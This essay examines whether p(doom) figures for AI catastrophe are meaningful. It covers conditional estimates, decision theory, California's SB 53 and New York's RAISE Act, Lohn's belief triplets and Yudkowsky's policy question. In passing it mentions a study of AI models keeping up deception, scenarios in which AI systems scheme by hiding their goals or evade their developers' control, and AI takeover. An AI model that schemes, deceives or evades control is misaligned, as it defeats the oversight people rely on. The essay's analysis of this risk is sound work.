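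The prediction about misquotation is plausible. The full title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027, but omits the assumption that nobody slows down on purpose. Christiano's recent estimates have also lost some precision. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the chance of an AI takeover is "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The introduction to the lectures puts it at perhaps as high as 50% if people don't take significant extra precautions. That condition is weaker, because a company could skip the precautions without going as fast as possible. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz's summary of a podcast from the same month, keeps the condition about speed but replaces takeover with things ending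 "disastrously".

All three versions are conditional. A reader who ignored the condition and compared the 50% with Christiano's earlier 22% for takeover would conclude that his estimate had more than doubled. Part of the increase may be real, since he cites recent evidence of danger, but he also hopes that people will do better than building AI as fast as they can.

These examples support publishing the two estimates together, so that the second corrects a misreading of the first, but they don't show that the question about present techniques is useless. That question needs a date, because "present techniques" will mean something different in each year's survey. If the answer fell from 90% to 60% over five years, that might mean the techniques had become safer, which would be useful to know, but it would not mean that respondents had changed their minds about the techniques of 2026.

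### Whether an unconditional number is fatalistic

The LessWrong critic argues that an unconditional p(doom) hides people's power to change the outcome. It treats them like spectators putting odds on a football match, when they are players who have to decide what to do. If a man tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign of weak commitment and reply with 14%, and the exchange makes divorce more likely. Similarly, a leader who predicts that other countries won't slow AI development signals that her own country won't either.

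The number can also mislead in the opposite direction. The critic has met people who give a low p(doom) because they think racing ahead would be extremely dangerous and therefore expect humanity to slow down. To a listener, their low number sounds like a reason not to slow down.

An unconditional estimate already accounts for what people might do, so the charge of fatalism is mistaken as a point about probability. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 40% chance if governments race to build superintelligence and a 10% chance if they agree on limits, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 25%, and she can believe this and still work hard for an agreement.

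One defender of p(doom) added that almost nobody can change the probability much. He thought the difference in risk between his own best and worst choices was probably less than 0.01 percentage points. In the example, a campaigner who raises the chance of an agreement from 50% to 50.01% reduces the risk by only 0.003 points. For her, 25% is an accurate estimate of the risk whatever she decides to do.

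A government may be in a different position. When one president's decision determines whether there is an agreement, the risk is 10% if she signs and 40% if she doesn't. The 25% figure is correct only for someone who thinks she is equally likely to do either. It can't help her decide, because it depends on a guess about what she will decide. She needs the conditional figures, as does the head of a leading AI company whose rivals would slow down if it did.

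A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts when several powerful actors are watching one another. Suppose two governments will each accept limits on AI only if they expect the other to. If a trusted forecaster announces that both will race and that the risk of catastrophe is 40%, both race and the forecast is accurate. If she instead announces that both will accept limits and that the risk is 10%, that forecast is accurate too, so the facts alone don't determine a single correct one. Nobody has shown that published p(doom) figures affect governments in this way, and a frightening number might instead persuade them to cooperate.

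Ordinary people together have more influence than the defender's calculation suggests. A thousand campaigners who each reduced the risk by 0.003 points would reduce it by 3 points if their effects added up. One participant thought people should count themselves as part of such a group when deciding what to do. Another doubted that one person's decision is closely tied to many other people's. Either way, an organisation that coordinates a thousand people can reasonably ask what difference they would all make together.

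Some people who seem to give an unconditional probability are assuming that nobody responds to the danger. A commenter suspected that p(doom) often means this. If so, the forecaster in the example would report 40%, while someone with the same beliefs who allowed for an agreement would report 25%. Stating the assumption removes this confusion.

Even a stated condition can be ambiguous, as it was in the adversarial collaboration's forecasts about regulation. An example with a treaty shows how much this can matter. Suppose a frightening AI incident is as likely as not, and a treaty reduces the risk by two fifths in either case:

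| | Chance of a treaty | Catastrophe with a treaty | Catastrophe without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening incident | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| No incident | 10% | 6% | 10% |

In this example, most treaties follow an incident, and an incident is a sign that AI is dangerous. As a result, the chance of catastrophe is about 27% given a treaty and 22% given none. But the chance of catastrophe would be 18% if governments adopted the treaty whether or not there was an incident, and 30% if they never adopted it.

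One remedy is to ask about the incident and the treaty together, as in the table. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that ten such yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but perhaps manageable for an AI forecaster. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A survey of people could instead ask them to assume that governments adopted the treaty for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI had turned out to be.

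## The objection that different decisions need different quantities

In the treaty example, a government deciding whether to sign needed two probabilities of catastrophe, one with the treaty in force and one without it. Critics of a common question argue more generally that people want estimates of AI risk partly to decide what to do, and that someone choosing between two actions needs to know how each would change the chances of the outcomes she cares about. They say legislators, AI companies and disaster planners choose between different actions and care about different outcomes, so a probability that suits one may be useless to the others.

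Decision theory makes the argument exact. For two actions a and b, the amount by which a is better than b is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of

[P(outcome given a) − P(outcome given b)] × value of the outcome.

If the sum is positive, a is the better choice. "Given a" means that somebody deliberately takes the action, as when governments adopt the treaty whether or not there has been a frightening incident. If a and b are the only options, the unconditional probability of an outcome is the average of the two probabilities in the brackets, weighted by how likely each action is. Many pairs of probabilities have the same weighted average, so the difference between the two can't be calculated from the unconditional probability alone.

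### Two forecasters who both say 25%

Forecaster A gives AI a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if countries don't coordinate to limit it, and a 10% chance if they do. She thinks coordination is 25% likely, so her overall estimate is

75% × 30% + 25% × 10% = 25%.

Forecaster B thinks the risk is 25% whether or not countries coordinate, perhaps because he expects them to cheat on any agreement. If a survey asked only for the unconditional probability, the two forecasters would give the same answer.

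Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of coordination from 25% to 35%, which would lower A's estimate of the risk to 23%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, A expects the campaign to save 160 million lives on average, while B expects it to save none. A therefore has reason to spend a lot on the campaign, but B would support it only for some other benefit.

Other decisions depend on the 25% itself. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can't affect the risk, so she needs an unconditional estimate with a suitable date. The objection therefore applies much less to people who only have to prepare for the risk than to people who might change it.

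Published estimates sometimes include the figures that A would need. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a plan the project calls Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the project's forecasters give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan. He thinks that under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

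As a rough illustration, if "more likely than not" means 50%, current conditions would continue without the plan, and AIs turning on people counts as a total catastrophe, the plan would reduce the risk by 35 percentage points. But the overall probability would be between 43% and about 48%, depending on how likely the plan is. A reader who saw only "about 45%" would not learn that an agreement might remove more than two thirds of the risk.

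The calculation depends on treating two differently worded outcomes as the same. If AIs turned on people and people defeated them, there might be no total catastrophe, and the benefit of the plan would be smaller than 35 points. The decision formula subtracts the probabilities of one outcome under two actions, so both probabilities must use the same definition and deadline. Action-conditional estimates therefore need shared definitions at least as much as unconditional ones do. The objection is a reason not to require everyone to use the same condition, but it doesn't justify leaving the outcome undefined.

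### Conditions that researchers use

In his public complaint about p(doom), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave as his first reason that "you want action-conditional doom". He added that people with the same number may have wildly different models, which is true of A and B. (He would rather ask which policy would prevent extinction, a question with difficulties of its own.)

One participant in the discussion that followed said that the most valuable numbers were probabilities of a bad outcome given both the facts about misalignment and the strategy for reducing the risk. One comment mentioned estimating the risk separately for cases where AI systems scheme (hide their real goals until they can act on them) and cases where they don't, as well as the case where a responsible AI company has a three-year lead over its rivals. Another participant saw no particular need for a common question resembling p(doom).

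A researcher's estimates might look like this:

| | Catastrophe with weak precautions | Catastrophe with strong precautions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems scheme | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| AI systems don't scheme | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

If she thinks scheming is 40% likely, strong precautions reduce the overall risk from 34% to 15%. Suppose the precautions delay useful products so much that she would adopt them only for a reduction of more than 10 points. She should adopt them, since the reduction is 19 points. But she would do better to find out first whether the systems scheme, and take the precautions only if they do. Counting the delay as equivalent to 10 points of risk, the expected benefit would rise from 9 points to 40% × (40 − 10) = 12 points.

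A reliable test for scheming could therefore reduce the risk she faces by up to 3 percentage points. She could not calculate this reduction from either 34% or 15%, let alone from an average of the two. Someone planning research needs all four probabilities in the table, as well as the chance of scheming.

### Two forecasters who both say 20%

A probability can also be too broad for a decision because it combines different outcomes. Forecasters C and D both give AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. C's figure combines a 2% chance of extinction with an 18% chance of a disaster that would kill 800 million people, a tenth of those alive, but from which civilization would recover. D gives each outcome a 10% chance.

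A government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would store food and backup equipment, halving the deaths in a recoverable disaster but doing nothing to prevent extinction. The second would fund safety research, reducing the chance of extinction by a fifth but leaving the risk of a recoverable disaster unchanged.

| Expected lives saved | Recovery planning | Extinction prevention |
|---|---|---|
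| C: 2% extinction, 18% recoverable | 72 million | 32 million |
| D: 10% extinction, 10% recoverable | 40 million | 160 million |

C's figures favour recovery planning and D's favour extinction prevention. For example, C puts the probability that the research prevents extinction at one fifth of 2%, or 0.4%, which is 32 million expected lives saved out of 8 billion.

The ranking also depends on how much worse extinction is than a recoverable disaster. Counting only deaths, it is ten times as bad. The two forecasters would disagree about which programme to fund as long as the ratio was between 2.5 and 22.5. Someone who also counted the people who would never be born might think extinction thousands of times worse, and would choose extinction prevention on either forecaster's figures. Splitting the 20% would still show her how much the research was worth, but would not change which programme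 came first.

Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction between likelihood and severity. The expected loss from an event is the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens:

E[L] = P(E) × E[L given E].

C and D both put the first factor at 20%, but the average loss if a catastrophe happens is about 1.5 billion lives on C's figures and 4.4 billion on D's. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, endpoint, evidence and assumptions about how people deploy AI are clear. They add that expressing the loss as a number requires choices about values that can't be derived from the equation.

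They also warn against judging a policy only by the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. On C's figures, that chance is 90%. Suppose a policy prevents half of the recoverable disasters and a tenth of the extinctions. The probability of a recoverable disaster falls to 9%, and the probability of extinction falls to 1.8%. But the chance of recovery after a catastrophe also falls, to about 83%, because the policy mainly prevents disasters that people would have survived. A minister whose target was to raise this figure might therefore reject a policy that makes both outcomes less likely.

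### What laws and companies measure

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is a law about transparency in the development of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The definition's alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

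The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dangers the law addresses: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade their developer's or user's control. A model that helped terrorists kill 60 people could meet the law's threshold. Few people would call those deaths doom, and someone who gives human extinction a 0.01% chance might still think such an attack likely.

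The low threshold suits a law because regulators can learn from an attack that kills 60 people, and a court can decide whether a company was responsible. Nobody could enforce a law after human extinction. The law also concerns the risk from one developer's models, while p(doom) covers the risk from AI worldwide.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the act's original text with language similar to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from releasing information that is otherwise publicly available. The definition also excludes harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute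 to the harm.

These exclusions focus on the difference a model makes. Suppose a group trying to build a biological weapon has a 1% chance of success using public sources and a 3% chance with a model's help. The total risk is then 3%, but the model is responsible for only 2 percentage points of it. This difference has the same form as the brackets in the decision formula, with releasing the model and keeping it private as the two actions.

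Risks to the public can accumulate even if each company's share looks small. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of one another. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A regulator inspecting one company needs the 0.1%, and an emergency planner needs something closer to the 9.5%. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, which compares published estimates with safety limits from other industries, cautions that those limits apply per event or per year. p(doom) is the probability of a disaster that could happen to civilization only once.

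AI companies also set capability thresholds for their models. A company might decide that any model able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. To apply this threshold, the company needs to know whether a model has that ability. It can test for this, but it could not determine from any test of the model whether the probability of human extinction had reached 10%.

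Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to choose among safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they then stop it. If these are 80% and 70%, the safeguards stop the behaviour 56% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would increase this to 63%, while raising the chance of stopping the behaviour once detected to 90% would increase it to 72%. If the two improvements cost the same, the company should make the second.

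Two executives could agree on all these figures but have very different p(doom)s because they disagree about what other companies will do. The narrower estimates are also easier to check, at least for current systems. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that findings from current systems may not apply to more capable ones, so good results in today's tests would not show that the same safeguards will work later.

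### What a proposal to slow AI needs

Proposals to delay superintelligence address larger risks than the two state laws do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting its development until people can build it safely. It argues that humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from other uses of AI, but that sufficiently capable AI systems could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction. The probability of more than 50 deaths would therefore be a poor guide to the value of the halt. The paper adds that a halt would also help with many other risks. A full assessment would therefore need separate probabilities for several outcomes.

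The AI Futures Project proposes a temporary delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready. A government considering this plan has to decide how long to wait, so it needs an estimate of the risk for each possible length of delay.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) considers the collapse of the agreement the greatest danger of waiting, followed by cheating. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to produce dangerous superintelligence. But better chips and algorithms would gradually make secret development easier. A long delay would also leave people exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might prevent.

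Suppose the risk from AI is 40% with no delay and halves with every five years of waiting, while all the dangers of waiting together add half a percentage point per year. Treating the two risks as mutually exclusive, the totals are:

| Delay | Risk from AI | Risk added by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 years | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| 10 years | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 15 years | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
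| 20 years | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 25 years | 1.25% | 12.5% | 13.75% |

Total risk is lowest after a delay of about 17 years, when one more year of waiting would add as much risk as it removed. The two risks become equal after about 13 years, but at that point waiting still removes more risk than it adds. If the dangers of waiting grew by 2 points a year, the best delay would be only about 7 years.

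These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates. But a government still has to consider how the two risks change over time, and a single p(doom) wouldn't help it do that.

### What Blackwell's theorem does and doesn't show

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about how well people can decide with different sources of information, and it seems to strengthen the case against a common question. Suppose a summary can be written using only the full report. If reading the report takes no money, time or effort, a reader will never do better, on average, with only the summary than with the report, whatever she is deciding. If the summary also loses information that she can't reconstruct, there is at least one decision for which she will do worse with it.

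For example, A estimates in her full report that the risk of catastrophe is 30% without coordination and 10% with it, and that the chance of coordination is 25%. Her summary gives only the overall risk, which is 25%. A donor considering the campaign needs the separate 30% and 10% estimates, while the summary is enough for the person saving for retirement. The full report serves both, because anyone who wants the overall risk can calculate it from the other three figures.

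The theorem assumes that reading takes no time or effort. A minister with ten minutes might decide better after reading one clear figure than after skimming fifty conditional ones. The theorem also concerns a single person's decision. When two rival governments react to each other, extra information can make both worse off.

A bigger problem for the critics is that few people who give a p(doom) provide a detailed report that a common question would shorten. Some do, such as Paul Christiano, and replacing his separate estimates with one number would lose information. But most lists of p(doom) figures contain only one loosely defined estimate per person. Nobody could derive the answers to a common question from such a list, or the list from those answers. By Blackwell's theorem, which of the two is more useful then depends on the decision.

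In a simple example, one official wants to know whether experts consider the risk of extinction high or low, and another wants to know the same about the risk of recoverable disasters. Before the officials hear from the experts, high and low are equally likely for each risk, and the two answers are independent. The table shows how often each official will be right if she makes her best guess.

| What the officials receive | Right about extinction | Right about recoverable disasters |
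|---|---|---|
| Both answers, with labels | 100% | 100% |
| Only the answer about extinction | 100% | 50% |
| One of the answers at random, without a label | 75% | 75% |
| One of the answers at random, with a label | 75% | 75% |

The second row represents the common question, and the third represents today's unlabelled estimates. Half of the time, an unlabelled answer is about a given official's subject and is therefore right for her. When it is about the other subject, it is still right for her half of the time by luck. The official concerned with extinction should prefer the common question, and her colleague should prefer the unlabelled answers. The critics are right that a common question can harm someone, but not having one can also harm someone.

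Labels don't raise the 75%, but with them an official can see whether she has an answer to her question or is only guessing. If she is guessing, she can commission another survey before making an expensive decision. Since anyone can ignore a label, Blackwell's theorem implies that free labels don't make any reader's own decisions worse on average. This supports a reporting rule for people with very different decisions to make, as long as the rule doesn't discourage experts from answering.

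### When a standard displaces other questions

A shared question harms the treaty negotiator only if it replaces one she needs, which depends mainly on how many questions there is room to ask.

Suppose a survey has room for twenty questions, and its designer adds a standard question about extinction by 2100. She has to drop one of her own, but she can choose the least useful. The standard question takes up 5% of the survey, but dropping the other one probably reduces the survey's value by less than 5%. Adding two or three standard questions would reduce it more, though still not by much in a survey of that length.

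In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the organisers needed a shared definition of the outcome to compare how much each possible crux would change the participants' forecasts. That definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes that one researcher feared from AI takeover, but this was a fault in the choice of outcome, which different conditions would not have corrected.

An interviewer may have time to ask an AI company's chief executive only one question. If he would otherwise have asked how a treaty would change the risk, replacing that with the standard question would lose something valuable. More often, he would have asked for a p(doom), and a question about extinction by 2100 would be clearer. People who already ask precise questions should therefore worry about the critics' argument much more than people who ask vague ones.

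A standard question can also draw attention away from answers to other questions, even if people keep publishing them. If an official body announced one probability of catastrophe every year, newspapers might report it and ignore the conditional estimates in the same document. This danger is realistic, since people already repeat Hinton's 10 to 20% with different outcomes and deadlines, but that example also shows that details get lost without a standard. An official body could reduce the problem by announcing two probabilities together, such as 30% without coordination and 10% with it.

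A well-known estimate might also influence people's answers. *In partial defence of p(doom)* acknowledges that p(doom) can lead people to copy one another's estimates or guess what others will say, and may discourage them from sharing unusual beliefs. It notes that this would happen even if nobody stated a number. A standard question could make it worse, because everyone would know the accepted answer to the exact question they were asked. Organisers could collect each person's estimate before showing anyone the average, but respondents could still remember the previous year's result.

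The objection is most serious when an institution ties a decision to a risk estimate. Suppose a government promises to seek an international agreement whenever the average expert puts the chance of catastrophe above 20%. A panel of experts who agreed with A and a panel who agreed with B would both report 25% and trigger the policy, although the second panel would expect the agreement to achieve nothing. If the first panel became convinced that governments were about to coordinate, its estimate would fall towards 10%, and the government would no longer have to seek the agreement that had made the experts more hopeful. To avoid both problems, the government would have to base its promise on how much an agreement would reduce the risk.

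## Whether the shared quantity should be a probability at all

Every quantity considered so far has been a probability, conditional or unconditional. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. There are no records of past AI catastrophes to count, so a p(doom) only expresses how confident somebody is. Some critics therefore want people to share something else.

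### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability handles randomness well and ignorance badly. His main example is a six-sided die of which somebody has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. She can describe her chances of rolling a star in three ways:

- Her Belief is 1/6, because she knows that one side of the six has a star. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for a claim.
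- Her probability might be 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star and she has no reason to think the others are different.
- Her Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against a claim.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If she turned the die over and looked at them, all three figures would become the same number.

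Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 1. Lohn illustrates this with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80% Belief in his guilt, but it doesn't have 20% Belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation is no evidence either way.

Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI risk is much more like not knowing what is on a die's sides than not knowing how it will land. He cites a study in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. That figure measures randomness in the models' behaviour, but experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people outside a test or how society would respond.

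To record ignorance separately, Lohn proposes a triplet [C, N, I], whose entries are certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. They add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C ÷ (C + N),

which leaves ignorance out. Two experts can therefore both report 25% with very different triplets. For [0.25, 0.75, 0], the calculation is 0.25 ÷ 1, and for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it is 0.001 ÷ 0.004. The first expert thinks she knows everything relevant and that catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second has almost no evidence in either direction, and what little he has happens to favour safety by three to one.

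The formula itself is open to question. A footnote in the brief likens ignorance to starting from even odds, but splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives different probabilities:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
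| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn includes the last triplet because he suspects that some people who say "25% probability" mean 25% Belief. His formula implies that someone with weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it should be certain it will happen, which can't be right. So the two 25% triplets show that one number can represent very different amounts of knowledge, but only for people who ignore what they don't know when they choose a probability.

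Lohn also applies triplets to the adversarial collaboration, in which the two groups' initial medians differed by a factor of 250. The groups could have had identical Belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned participants. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts this, because the two groups' arguments suggest different levels of Belief. But nobody asked the participants about their ignorance, so he can't calculate their triplets.

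### Combining two experts

In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. An analyst who wants to combine these into a single assessment must first decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

Suppose they represent confidence. The chance that both experts are right about a catastrophe is 15% × 20% = 3%, and the chance that both are right about safety is 85% × 80% = 68%. In the other 29%, the experts contradict each other, and the analyst has to choose a rule for handling the conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

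Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have instead read the same articles and drawn different conclusions, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. He also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and so assigns the other 70% of each assessment to ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
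|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is confidence in safety | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is confidence in safety | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

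The same two statements thus produce a combined Belief from 3% to 32%. To get comparable figures, people would have to agree on what the remainder means and which rule to use, as well as on the event.

Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that some combinations are paradoxical. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes it certain.

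He also concedes that experts have had more practice with probability and may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately. He grants that both approaches try to "quantify the unknowable". His main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly.

### What the triplets leave undecided

Early in the brief, Lohn sets aside the question of how much destruction counts as catastrophic. He considers the use of probability a deeper problem, but a triplet needs a defined event just as much as a percentage does. For example, an expert might give [0.05, 0.45, 0.5] for human extinction by 2100 and [0.2, 0.1, 0.7] for AI takeover by then. If an interviewer asks her how plausible an AI catastrophe is, she could answer 55% or 90%, depending on which event she takes the question to mean.

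Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that should guide action, object instead that a range may not be enough to make a decision. Suppose somebody offers a ticket that pays $6 if the half-seen die lands on a star. The ticket is worth $1 by Belief, $2 by probability and $4 by Plausibility. If it costs $3, the buyer has to accept or refuse, and the range from $1 to $4 doesn't settle which. The highest price she would pay shows the probability she is acting on, even if she calls it something else.

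Relying on Belief alone can also make her miss a certain profit. She has 1/6 Belief in a star and 2/6 Belief in a blank, so she would pay at most $1 for a ticket on a star and $2 for a ticket on a blank. If a seller offered the two separately, at $1.50 and $2.50, she would refuse both, even though together they cost $4 and are certain to pay $6.

Governments face similar choices. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. For an expert whose triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief is far below that threshold and Plausibility is far above it. Lohn expects that high Plausibility may motivate "more aggressive policy action". But a minister who acted on Plausibility alone would have to guard against almost every unprecedented danger, because there is rarely much evidence against one. That would include the danger that the programme itself would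 somehow cause a disaster.

A triplet can still help with one kind of decision, whether to learn more before acting. The buyer of the $3 ticket would like to see the other three sides first, because her chance of a star could turn out to be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. If she had seen all six sides and found two stars, her probability would also be 1/3, but looking again would be pointless. A Bayesian can express this difference by saying how far she expects her probability to move, although Lohn objects that spreading probability over a range usually means assuming the shape of the distribution without good reason.

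### The minimum policy that would prevent extinction

Yudkowsky's complaint about p(doom) included the lack of action-conditional probabilities, but some of his other reasons would apply even to a perfectly defined number. As *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)* reports, he thinks that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may damage a person's thinking, and that most people lack the training to give such numbers meaningfully. He also compares the social role of p(doom) to that of an astrological sign. He had advised against turning non-numerical reasoning into apparent probabilities as early as 2008, writing that ["Numbers should come from numbers."]

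He suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One participant in the discussion answered on the assumption that nobody can reliably align superintelligence. If building AGI takes vastly more computing power than today's models use, this participant would want a permanent global halt enforced jointly by China and the United States. If a training run costing under $50 million is enough, he thinks perhaps no policy would work. A high p(doom) would not have shown that his choice of policy depends on the cost of the computing needed to build AGI.

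Talking about policies can also get people past a deadlock. Another participant recalled arguing fruitlessly about the value of free speech, then quickly reaching agreement once he described the rules he wanted for social media.

Critics asked whose policy the question referred to. A United Nations treaty, a rule made by American regulators and a change of heart among the heads of twenty AI laboratories are all policies. Someone could think the treaty would prevent extinction while the American rule would achieve little. A survey could fix this by specifying who would adopt the policy.

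They also asked why there should be a single policy. Several measures might be sufficient together although none is sufficient alone, and asking for one could draw attention to dramatic actions. A defender replied that "X and Y" is itself a policy, which seems right. The word "necessary" is harder to defend. If a long pause and a strict limit on AI chips would each prevent extinction, neither is necessary. One reader therefore suggested asking only for a minimal sufficient policy. (Another saw no virtue in doing the minimum.)

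The hardest part of the question to repair is "prevent". Every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and one critic asked whether Yudkowsky meant a chance of 50%, 10%, 1% or 0%. Suppose a forecaster holds these views:

| Policy | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% |
| Compulsory safety tests | 8% |
| Ten-year international pause | 2% |
| Permanent global halt | 0.5% |

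Her minimum sufficient policy is compulsory tests if "prevent" means a chance below 10%, the pause if it means below 5%, and the halt if it means below 1%. Two people with exactly her beliefs could give different answers because one tolerates more risk.

A defender of the question found this objection pedantic, because someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that replacing it will work. But predicting the future is much harder than fixing a door. One critic imagined asking in 1875, 1920, 1945 or 2025 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. He would rather ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how.

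Participants tried to make "prevent" more precise without choosing a percentage. One proposed asking for a policy after which preventing extinction from AI would no longer be civilization's top priority. The answer would depend on how people rank other problems, so someone terrified of nuclear war might be satisfied with a weak AI policy. Another suggested keeping existential risk from AI no higher than roughly the background risk of nuclear war, but this is still a probability threshold, and people also disagree about the risk of nuclear war.

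Even with a fixed threshold, an answer would not show how much difference a forecaster expects the policy to make. Suppose the threshold is 5% and two forecasters both name the ten-year pause. One expects it to reduce the chance of extinction from 60% to 4%, the other from 6% to 4%. The first would probably accept a pause with far greater downsides. A survey could count how many respondents name each policy, but measuring how much each respondent expects the policy to reduce the risk would require probabilities.

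### What changed someone's mind

The LessWrong critic of p(doom) would rather learn what evidence people have than what probability they give. In the critic's example, a man with a gloomy temperament begins with odds of 99 to 1, or 99%, that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns about a promising technique for aligning AI. It doesn't solve the whole problem, so he still gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

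Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds of a claim equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. His odds of extinction have fallen by a factor of 99 ÷ 9 = 11, so he treats the evidence as 11 times as probable if humanity survives as if it goes extinct.

Suppose a woman who puts extinction at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, meets this man. She may become more worried if he tells her only his final figure, but if he describes the technique and she agrees about its value, her odds fall to 1 to 99, a probability of 1%.

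*Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* makes the same case with a coin that has a 20% chance of being biased towards heads. Jane flips it five times and concludes that it is 65% likely to be biased. James flips it another five times and, from his flips alone, concludes 39%. The average of their estimates is 52%, but the correct probability given all ten flips is 83%. The likelihood ratio in favour of bias is about 7.5 to 1 from her flips and 2.5 to 1 from his, which multiply to about 19 to 1. Multiplying that by the starting odds of 1 to 4 gives nearly 5 to 1, or about 83%.

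Starting probabilities can have a larger effect when combining the estimates of Lohn's two experts, who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Suppose they studied independent evidence. If both started at 50%, each found evidence of safety, and the combined probability is about 4%, the same as under Dempster's rule. If both started at 1%, each found strong evidence of danger, and the combined probability is about 81%. Nobody can tell which result is right without knowing where the experts started.

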